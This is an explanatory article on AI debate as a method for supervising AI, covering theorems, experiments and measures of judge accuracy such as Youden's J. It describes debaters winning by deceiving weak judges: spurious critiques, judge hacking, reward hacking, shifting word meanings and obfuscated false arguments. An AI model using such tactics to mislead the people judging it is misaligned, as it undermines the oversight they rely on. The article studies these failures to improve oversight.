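# Does AI debate favour the side that attacks, and can judges tell a defended claim from a refuted one?

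## How AI debate works and how an advantage for one side is measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system the judge picks gets the reward. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train AI. Researchers have since tried it with student debaters and with language models, using people and models as judges, and their results are mixed. The disagreement concerns whether the format favours the side that attacks, and whether a judge can tell a claim that has survived an attack from one that has not.

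Developers train much of today's AI on approval. People, or models standing in for them, score outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works as long as the scorer can recognise good work. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can judge others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues point out that on harder tasks, an answer's flaws can be too subtle for the judge to find. Training on approval then starts to reward answers that merely look right. A second AI could search for flaws, but its criticisms may also be mistaken, so someone has to check them, and then someone has to check that assessment. In debate, two AI systems continue this exchange until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle.

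The 2018 paper illustrates this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska. The other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater gives up because it sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. Other relevant considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures, never came up. The judge sees only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument, and the hope is that two strong opponents will have picked the one that matters.

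That hope rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an analogy from complexity theory and say that whether it holds in any real setting is an empirical question. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post introducing the method to a general audience, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. It also says that people may be poor judges, either because they cannot assess even the smallest disputed point or because they believe what they want to believe.

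### From verdict to reward

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Once trained, a system can answer questions without an opponent or judge. The two debaters are normally copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. Anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's.

In a recent experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI model's verdicts as the reward. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a solution ending in a final answer. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong. A smaller model, which stays fixed during training, acts as the judge, reading both and deciding whether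 the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times independently. The proposer earns *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic earns 1 − *r*, so if six votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Training then shifts the model, in each role, toward responses that earned more. In a longer version, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as its solution. The researchers use the answer key only to measure how often the judge and the proposer were right, not for debate training.

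Debaters are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, which is only as reliable as the judge. A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes people's prior beliefs and biases among the things a capable debater might learn to exploit.

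### Who attacks and who defends

Much of the experimental work has used assigned-sides debate, in which the experimenter gives each debater one of two answers to defend. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such debates with people in every role, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters argued in short messages and could show the judge brief quotations, which the software marked as genuine. At the end, the judge gave each answer a probability. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge lost about a third of a point for putting 80% on the right answer and more than three points for putting 10% on it. Each debater's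 score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

Carro and colleagues used the same basic form, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. The debates were about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote each round at the same time so that neither had a last-mover advantage, the gain from speaking when the other side can no longer reply.

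Assigning sides is a good way to test whether the debater with the true answer tends to beat the debater with the false one, but a poor way to test whether attack beats defence. Both debaters attack and defend, so a judge who is too easily impressed by objections would be too easily impressed by those from either side.

In the proposer-critic form, the proposer gives an answer and defends it while the critic argues against it, so a judge who overrates objections favours the critic. The critic's incentives vary between studies, which affects how their results should be read. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the answer. If the answer is correct, the critic can either lose honestly or win with a spurious critique, an objection that is presented as decisive but identifies no real error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky,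 Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can instead say whether it agrees with the proposer, and both can win, so it has no reason to attack an answer it believes.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests an intermediate format called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would give and the other must argue for the opposite answer.

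To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with a version that has no opponent. They usually use consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of training on human feedback, and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

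Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions, which makes it a worse adviser than most models would be if left alone. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used this baseline, said it was probably weak. In open consultancy, which Elasky and colleagues use, the consultant argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one. An even stricter test compares the judge's decision after a debate with the decision the judge would have made without help. Carro and colleagues do this by asking the same judge for an answer before and after the debate.

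### Telling a defended claim from a refuted one

After an objection and a reply, the judge has to decide whether the objection still stands. Elasky and colleagues print transcripts that show how this goes wrong. In one, the proposer had written a short program for a programming contest problem. For the input zero, the program prints 4 instead of the correct 1. The critic correctly objected that the program fails on this input, though it misreported the faulty output as 0. The judge responded with a table showing a special line for zero that the program does not contain, declared the critic mistaken, and accepted the program with 0.99 confidence.

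The opposite happened on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a set in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The proposer had the right grid, but the critic objected that one cell contained a 7, a number the puzzle never uses. The proposer quoted the row again, with a 6 in that cell, and the critic repeated the objection. The row refutes the objection, and a judge can confirm this by reading it, but a judge who only weighs the two speeches sees just an accusation and a denial.

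Most studies don't test this skill directly. They count the judge as successful when its final verdict matches the answer key. Suppose the contest program fails on an input of zero, but the critic misses this and invents a different fault. A judge who believes the invented fault will reject the program and be scored as correct. This does seem to happen. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model review the judges' written reasoning. For their weakest judge, a small model called Qwen3-4B, the reviewer labelled between 30% and 75% of correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, meaning that the judge had not done the work that would justify them. No human checked a sample of these labels, so the percentages are rough, but even 30% is a large share.

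Scoring by verdict can also make a critic lose despite raising a sound objection. In Kenton's 2026 experiment, the judge rules only on the final answer. If a proposer reaches the right number through a bad step and the critic correctly points to that step, the judge should still accept the answer. This is hard for a weak judge, who can no longer rely on the proposer's derivation and may have to solve the problem from scratch.

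Scoring the judge's reason as well as its verdict would help. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of AI judges outside debate, does this for citations of out-of-date documents. The judge must name the document and choose a reason from a fixed list, and it gets credit only if the reason is that a newer version has replaced the document. A judge that flags the right document for a "content error" gets no credit. A debate study could similarly ask the judge which objection decided its verdict, then check whether that objection was true.

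### Why the critic's win rate proves nothing

The critic's win rate is close to useless on its own as a measure of whether debate favours the attacker, because it counts rejections of correct and wrong answers together. Suppose three judges assess the same 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Judge A rejects 27 wrong answers and 7 correct ones, so the critic wins 34 times. Judge B rejects the same 27 wrong answers but also 56 correct ones, so the critic wins 83 times. Judge C ignores the debate and rejects 30 answers at random, on average 9 wrong and 21 correct. Judge C's critic therefore wins 30% of the time, which equals the share of wrong answers, so a win rate that matches the error rate is not evidence of good judging.

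| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 70) | 7 | 56 | 21 |
| Critic's wins (of 100) | 34 | 83 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 41% | 58% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0 |
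| Macro-F1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The three differ in the kind of mistake they make. A false acceptance happens when the judge accepts a wrong answer, because an attack on it failed or nobody attacked it. A false rejection happens when the judge rejects a correct answer, so that an attack on a true claim succeeds. False acceptances should be measured as a share of wrong answers, and false rejections as a share of correct answers.

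Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two. A judge who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would score 70%, well above Judge B and Judge C.

Youden's *J*, a statistic best known from medical testing, combines the two rates:

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

*J* measures how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. A judge who rejects correct and wrong answers equally often has a *J* of 0, whatever the overall rejection rate, and one who rejects correct answers more often than wrong ones has a negative *J*. *J* does not show which side benefits from the judge's mistakes, so we also have to look at the two rates separately. Judge A's errors favour neither side, Judge B's heavily favour the critic, and Judge C's favour the proposer.

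Experiments often show a trade-off between catching wrong answers and accepting right ones. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 open debates, adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

Elasky and colleagues report errors as shares of all rounds, which understates how often the judge accepted wrong answers. With Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging ARC puzzles, false acceptances made up 18.5% of debate rounds, but the proposer was wrong in only about 40% of rounds, so the judge accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Measuring the critic's effect also requires a baseline without debate. This judge rejected about a third of the correct answers when it saw them without arguments, but almost none after reading the debate. An experimenter who saw only a high rejection rate might attribute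 it to the critic, even if the judge already tended to reject answers without a debate.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is another way to fold the four counts into one number. Write *a* for correct answers accepted, *b* for wrong answers accepted, *c* for correct answers rejected and *d* for wrong answers rejected. Then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

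For Judge A this is (63 × 27 − 3 × 7) / √(66 × 34 × 70 × 30), or about 0.77. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random verdicts. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when all four counts are good, whereas a poor judge can have high accuracy when most answers are of one kind. Kenton's 2026 team tracks it through training and treats a falling value as the sign of reward hacking. Unlike *J*, the coefficient also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 95 in every 100 answers were correct and Judge A's error rates stayed the same, the coefficient would drop to about 0.50 while *J* stayed at 0.8. The coefficient can therefore fall because the proposer has improved a great deal, even if the judge has not changed.

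Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each score combines the share of those answers that the judge identified with the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right. Macro-F1 also penalises a judge who always gives the same verdict. In the example, it places Judge B below the random Judge C, while *J* and the Matthews coefficient put B slightly ahead, so the ranking of poor judges can depend on the measure.

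*J* has a special importance when verdicts serve as rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training with a checker that makes mistakes, under a common method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those scoring above average. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are bad, their equation for its change over time is

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J* / *σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

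where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. Above 0 bad answers die out, at 0 nothing is learned, and below 0 bad answers take over. Their experiments on Python programming, with errors deliberately added to the reward, showed the same turning point.

With *p* = 0.3 in that equation, the proposer learns nothing from Judge C. It still learns the right thing from Judge B, who sides with the critic against four in five correct answers, but at roughly a sixth of the speed it learns from Judge A. A proposer can therefore keep improving in a training run where the critic wins far too often.

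The model predicts the direction of learning only for the judge's current error rates, and those rates can change because debaters under training look for the judge's mistakes. *J* is also an average, so a judge with a fairly high *J* overall may have a negative one on exactly the questions where debaters have found a weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on real, imperfect program tests and found, as expected for a positive *J*, that wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common. Yet in one of those runs, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

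### Four views on which side gains

The optimistic view, which goes back to the 2018 proposal, is that debate favours the truthful attacker, because only a false claim has a real flaw to point out. A more pessimistic view is that debate favours a debater who makes a long false argument, since an honest critic may be sure the argument is wrong but unable to find the step that fails. Others expect the critic to win whether or not it is right, by making objections that sound decisive to a judge who cannot tell when they have been answered. Still others think neither side has a lasting advantage once the judge checks the claims for itself, in which case the judge's habits would matter more than who attacks and who defends.

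## The case that attacking favours the truth

A debater defending a false claim has to answer every question about it without slipping up, because a critic needs only one failed answer to defeat it. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this with photographs. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. The players can talk and draw rectangles on a blank version of the picture, and each can reveal one pixel, which is always genuine.

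Suppose the picture shows a cat. The honest player draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The other player, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit to a cat's eye and says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dishonest player now has to explain those pixels too, and the honest player can reveal one of them. Usually neither player has to reveal a pixel. A player who hears a false claim about a pixel can win by revealing it, so leaving the claim unanswered amounts to conceding it. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, but they found lying extremely difficult once both players knew how to play.

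### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

The argument is easier to check on a question with an exact answer, such as Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers. In a small case, a proposer says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can't count primes, but can add and can tell whether a single number is prime. The proposer must split its count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The critic then picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until one number is left.

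| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | How the proposer splits its count | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rejects the claim.

The proposer could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but could not have got rid of it. The two halves of a count must add up to the total, or the proposer loses immediately, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The same is true each time a range is split, so at least one path leads to an error on a single number, where the judge can see it. The critic's job is to find such a path.

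Now suppose the proposer had said 6 and split it truthfully at every step. Whichever half the critic picks each time, the count for it is true. The critic ends up disputing a single number that the proposer has right, so it cannot win.

Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes 20 steps, and the judge sees only one of those numbers. Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to a long simulation, where the debaters keep halving the stretch of time they disagree about until one step of the simulation is left. They think ordinary arguments can work this way too. A debater would state what the first half of a long argument establishes, and the dispute would then move into one of the halves.

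Attacking favours the truth only if the judge lets one exposed flaw decide the debate, and people don't usually judge that way. In competitive debating, judges penalise a speaker who leaves an opponent's point unanswered, but here the critic is supposed to ignore everything except the weakest branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving one after the critic has exposed the other. Arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are also a problem, because the conclusion can be likely even if any single piece is false. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that a critic can attack only overconfidence.

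### What the PSPACE theorem proves

Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one AI proposes a solution *x* and *H* only has to check it, *H* can settle the problems in NP, which include many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

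Adding a critic takes the judge further. The proposer now wins if some *x* exists such that, for every objection *y* the critic might raise, the judge still accepts. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every", giving

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

where *q* is the question. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes belongs to this class, and so does perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debaters produce the right answer.

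PSPACE also treats "yes" and "no" answers symmetrically. A program that answers a question with limited memory can answer the opposite question by flipping its output, so whenever PSPACE contains a problem, it contains the complement. (NP doesn't seem to have this property. A solution proves that a puzzle can be solved, but nobody knows a general way to prove briefly that a puzzle can't be.) The idealised debate therefore doesn't favour either answer. Whether the proposer argues for "yes" or "no", they win if the answer is correct and lose if it is wrong.

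This ideal judge makes no errors of either kind, so the critic wins exactly when the proposer is wrong. The theorem therefore shows that debate favours whichever side is right, rather than the attacker as such.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, with good reason. The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, which can't be done with human judges. It also assumes optimal play. They hoped that training would get close to optimal play, that both debaters would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that none of this would make the AI weaker, but the theorem doesn't prove any of these claims. One possible failure they mention is that the debaters become honest, forget how to deal with lies, and then lose to the next dishonest debater that training produces.

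### The first experiment: digits and pixels

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random from the non-black ones, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. When two players who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

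Both figures come from games in which the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The researchers also ran games in which the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
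| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Commitment has the largest effect. When the liar doesn't commit, the average falls to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Moving second helps in every row, by about 3 points when the liar has committed and by 14 to 17 points when it hasn't. Debate beats random pixels by less than 3 points in the worst case for honesty, where there are four pixels, the liar hasn't committed and the honest player moves first.

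The headline comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because a judge shown random pixels must choose among ten digits, while a judge of a debate with commitment compares only two. The researchers partly offset this by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and giving the liar the win if any of them worked. The games without commitment offer a fairer comparison, since the judge still chooses among ten digits. In those games, debate's gains were 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

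The players weren't trained models either, but search programs that could consult the judge directly and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. This is close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes, but errors remained. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels. To prove that a digit is not an 8, the honest player would want to show black where an 8 has a stroke, and the rules didn't allow it. Even a very strong critic can't refute a lie if the rules prevent it from showing the evidence.

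The experiment shows that an honest player can usually overcome an opponent's misleading selection of true facts, at least when the opponent has to commit to one story. Neither player could lie about a pixel, and like other debates with assigned sides, the experiment can't show whether attack beats defence.

### Making honesty affordable

Under the 2018 theorem, the truth would win, but the honest debater may need more computing power than anyone has to argue for it. To know which half of a prime count is wrong, the critic has to know the true counts. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* binary digits, or 2^100 steps for 200-digit binary numbers.

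Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, try to remove this burden. They consider tasks that someone could carry out in a feasible number of steps, some of which require human judgement, such as drafting a contract. Every passage of the contract needs to be right, and a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read the whole document for each training example would be far too expensive.

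Under their definition of a good debate protocol, the honest debater must be able to win with an amount of work that is polynomial in the size of the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This must hold whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". They present this as a precise version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

They then prove that such protocols exist. If the task takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps. For a million-step task, that is about twenty times the work of doing the task itself, ignoring constant factors. The judge needs on the order of *S* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. Roughly, the debaters lay out the computation and narrow their disagreement to one step, and a person rules on that step. In the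 contract example, a human rater would look at the same small number of sentences whether the document runs to ten pages or a thousand.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the authors extend the result to human judgements that vary at random. The honest side then wins with a probability above one half instead of every time, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates makes the outcome more reliable. They checked the main theorem for this case by computer, using the proof language Lean.

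Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to include an opponent. Complexity theory has well-known methods by which a single untrusted machine can convince a weak verifier, but they work for problems with exact mathematical definitions. The main theorems behind those methods fail when the computation relies on something nobody can write as a formula, such as human judgement. Having two competing debaters makes efficient checking possible again in these cases.

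The guarantee holds only if the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reaches a good answer through something like intuition and can't explain how. The debaters also have to predict what a human would say at each step, because they can't stop to ask. The 2018 proposal dropped the opponent after training, but this one keeps it. In use, the debate runs without human judges, and people trust an answer if the critic doesn't point out a flaw. They can't tell from the critic's silence whether the answer has no flaw or the critic missed it.

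### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures a judge's workload as the number of bits (binary digits) the judge must inspect, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

The main tool is cross-examination. A computation can be described as a network of simple gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its stated inputs. The judge reads the critic's choice, looks up that gate's output and two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. With a million gates, it takes about 20 bits to name one and 3 more to check it, so the judge reads about 23 bits of a record more than a million bits long.

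Applied to a judge's own checking procedure, the same trick shows that the judge needs to read only on the order of log *n* bits to settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently, where *n* is the length of the input. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log *n* bits, and looking at random places doesn't help much. According to the paper, around 20 queries suffice for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. That figure is nearer the minimum than the bound the proof guarantees, which would be about 63 if the judge's ordinary procedure took *n*³ gates, though 63 is still tiny compared with a million.

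Who speaks first changes the number by at most one, so this idealised format has no built-in favourite either. A critic who names a sound gate loses at once, because the judge looks at three bits and sees that they match. A critic therefore gains nothing from a spurious objection when the judge can check it this quickly and exactly. But the judge checks only the gate the critic names, so an error the critic misses goes through. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who never miss one. The paper's open problems include whether such short checks are enough when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

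### When truth-telling loses its advantage

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied what happens when a debate is too short for the question. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer and then take turns revealing one fact at a time, *N* facts each. They can't lie about the facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but never considers why a debater chose to reveal it. A debater's reward increases with how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

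If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, truth wins because either debater can reveal them all. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. The paper describes three sorts of question where this happens.

On some questions, one side has more to prove. Suppose the honest debater claims, correctly, that ten parts of a machine all work, and the judge starts out giving each part a 50% chance of working. With five turns, the honest debater can show that five parts work, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge still doesn't know about the other five parts, and so gives the claim a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of being true.

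On other questions, the verdict stays open until the last fact is known. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, knowing all but one leaves the judge at 50%. If the judge expects most switches to be off, the problem is in a way worse, because the judge confidently expects no more surprises, but each newly revealed "on" reverses the verdict, so whoever spoke last is ahead.

Finally, a debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem that ruins the opponent's case until the opponent reveals an equally unlikely fix. The passport objection to Bali in the earlier example works this way, with expedited service as the fix. An objection takes one turn, but the reply may take several, so the honest debater can run out of turns before getting to the evidence that matters. In this case the format favours the attacker for a reason unrelated to truth.

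Debate favours the truth more when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as different people's replies to a questionnaire. Their weights then add up, so speaking order doesn't matter and each side presents its strongest evidence first. The debate still has to be long enough for the truth to win. If the honest side has ten pieces of evidence with a weight of 1 each, and the other side has two with a weight of 3 each, the false answer leads by 6 to 2 after two turns each. The truth leads by 7 to 6 after seven turns each, because the other side has no evidence left after its second turn.

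Kovařík and Carey propose checking how much the result depends on who speaks first. In their model, the possible error is at least half of the difference that speaking order can make to the judge's final belief, so if swapping the order changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this, since the honest player lost most often in the games with the large second-mover advantage. But a small order effect doesn't show that a debate is accurate. In the example of the ten machine parts, speaking order makes no difference, and the judge still gives a true claim a 3% probability.

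Debate fails in the machine-parts case because debaters in the model can only reveal facts one by one, a restriction that the 2018 proposal doesn't have. They can't say "all ten parts work, and my opponent is welcome to name one that doesn't". If they could, one exchange would settle the matter, because the critic would have to name a part and the judge could test it. Kovařík and Carey say that sweeping claims like this, which an opponent can disprove, seem critical to making debate work. The stalling problem is harder to dismiss. In the tree argument, the judge prevents stalling by settling the one disputed point, but in a free-form debate nothing stops a critic from raising a new objection whenever the proposer has answered the last one.

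### A judge who is wrong about one leaf

The judge has to be able to settle the claims at the tree's endpoints, or leaves, but doesn't need to understand the subject to do so. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether one line of advanced algebra follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge who doesn't know the terms may still be able to see that it follows, just as one can see that all blorks are green if all blorks are frims and all frims are green.

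But the judge has to be right about every leaf, not just most of them, because the debaters choose where the debate ends up. Many people would think 91 is prime, though it is 7 × 13. Suppose the judge does too, and the debate is about how many primes there are up to 100. The right answer is 25. If the proposer gives it, the critic steers the dispute to 91 and wins, which is a false rejection. If the proposer says 26 and counts 91 as the extra prime, the only false leaf is one the judge believes, so the critic can't win and the result is a false acceptance.

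One mistaken belief in a hundred is enough to make a judge wrong, because strong debaters will find it. If a question's argument tree has a million leaves, a judge who errs on one leaf in a thousand could decide nearly every such debate wrongly. But the error can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on which of them needs it. Irving and colleagues respond to the worry about biased human judges by saying that debate must work above some level of judging ability, though they don't know whether people reach it.

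### A critic who can't find the flaw

Everything so far assumes an honest critic that knows which branch is false. If the critic takes a wrong turn, it enters a branch where everything is true and loses. In the search through a million numbers, a critic that guesses at each of the 20 steps has about one chance in a million of reaching the single false leaf. One that picks the right half 95% of the time reaches it in 36% of debates. This kind of weakness helps only a proposer with a wrong answer.

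In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can't sustain an adversarial exchange beyond a couple of turns because their accuracy decays, whereas human debaters can keep going for dozens or hundreds. He expects superintelligent models to manage this, so he thinks we can learn little about how they would debate from experiments on today's models. One could also see this as a weakness in the case for debate, because the theorems get their power from depth and models can't yet sustain deep debates.

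Even much stronger debaters might not be enough to give the true side an advantage. Doubly-efficient debate makes honesty computationally feasible if the honest side has a workable procedure to follow. In an online comment on when debate can succeed, Irving likewise lists as a condition that the first player knows how to answer claims correctly. A liar has no reason to stick to claims the honest side knows how to answer, and can offer an argument so long and tangled that neither debater can find the mistake. When the interviewer summed up the hope that the true side has an advantage, Irving answered that this is "not even true in theory" and that there is no good solution yet.

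Irving's objection doesn't come from a belief that alignment is hopeless. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk known for his pessimism, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by suggesting that superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. He still works on methods of this kind, and his objection to the founding claim is the narrower one that a lie can win because nobody knows where it is, even if anyone who did know could easily refute it.

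## The case that a long false argument can defeat an honest critic

The 2018 proposal relies on an honest debater knowing which of its opponent's claims is false. In the 2020 post *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and her OpenAI colleague Paul Christiano, who had co-written the proposal, described debates between people in which this condition failed. People who knew physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little about the subject. The first judges, paid online workers, did badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such a judge could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem alone.

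The debaters tried to win by any means, and when a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. Barnes and Christiano describe the tactics and remedies but do not report win rates.

### Tricks that new rules could stop

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters could evade an honest opponent's criticism by answering a different one or claiming that the real flaw was in the opponent's argument. A judge who doesn't know physics can't tell which of the two alleged flaws to pursue, but the debaters can. Barnes and Christiano therefore split the debate into rounds of claims and objections, and let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which dispute to continue. A debater who knows of a real flaw regains those points when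 the dispute reaches it, while one who has invented a flaw keeps losing points because there is no flaw to reach. This also penalises stalling, which Kovařík and Carey's model doesn't do.

Another trick was to change what a word meant partway through the argument. In a problem about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one part of the argument, and the ice alone in another. The judge saw only one part at a time, and each looked fine.

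The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the opponent can predict it, because both are the same model, and attack the part of the argument that needs the other meaning. If the copy answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so for human debaters Barnes and Christiano used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies a related idea in formal proof systems, where the verifier may rewind the prover.

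Some dishonest debaters made claims that were all true but together gave a false impression, so the new rules also let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Counting wins would reward exaggeration, because if the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the exaggerated figure looks better 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano's rules instead score debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities.

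### An error that nobody can find

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The researchers found no rule that stops such arguments.

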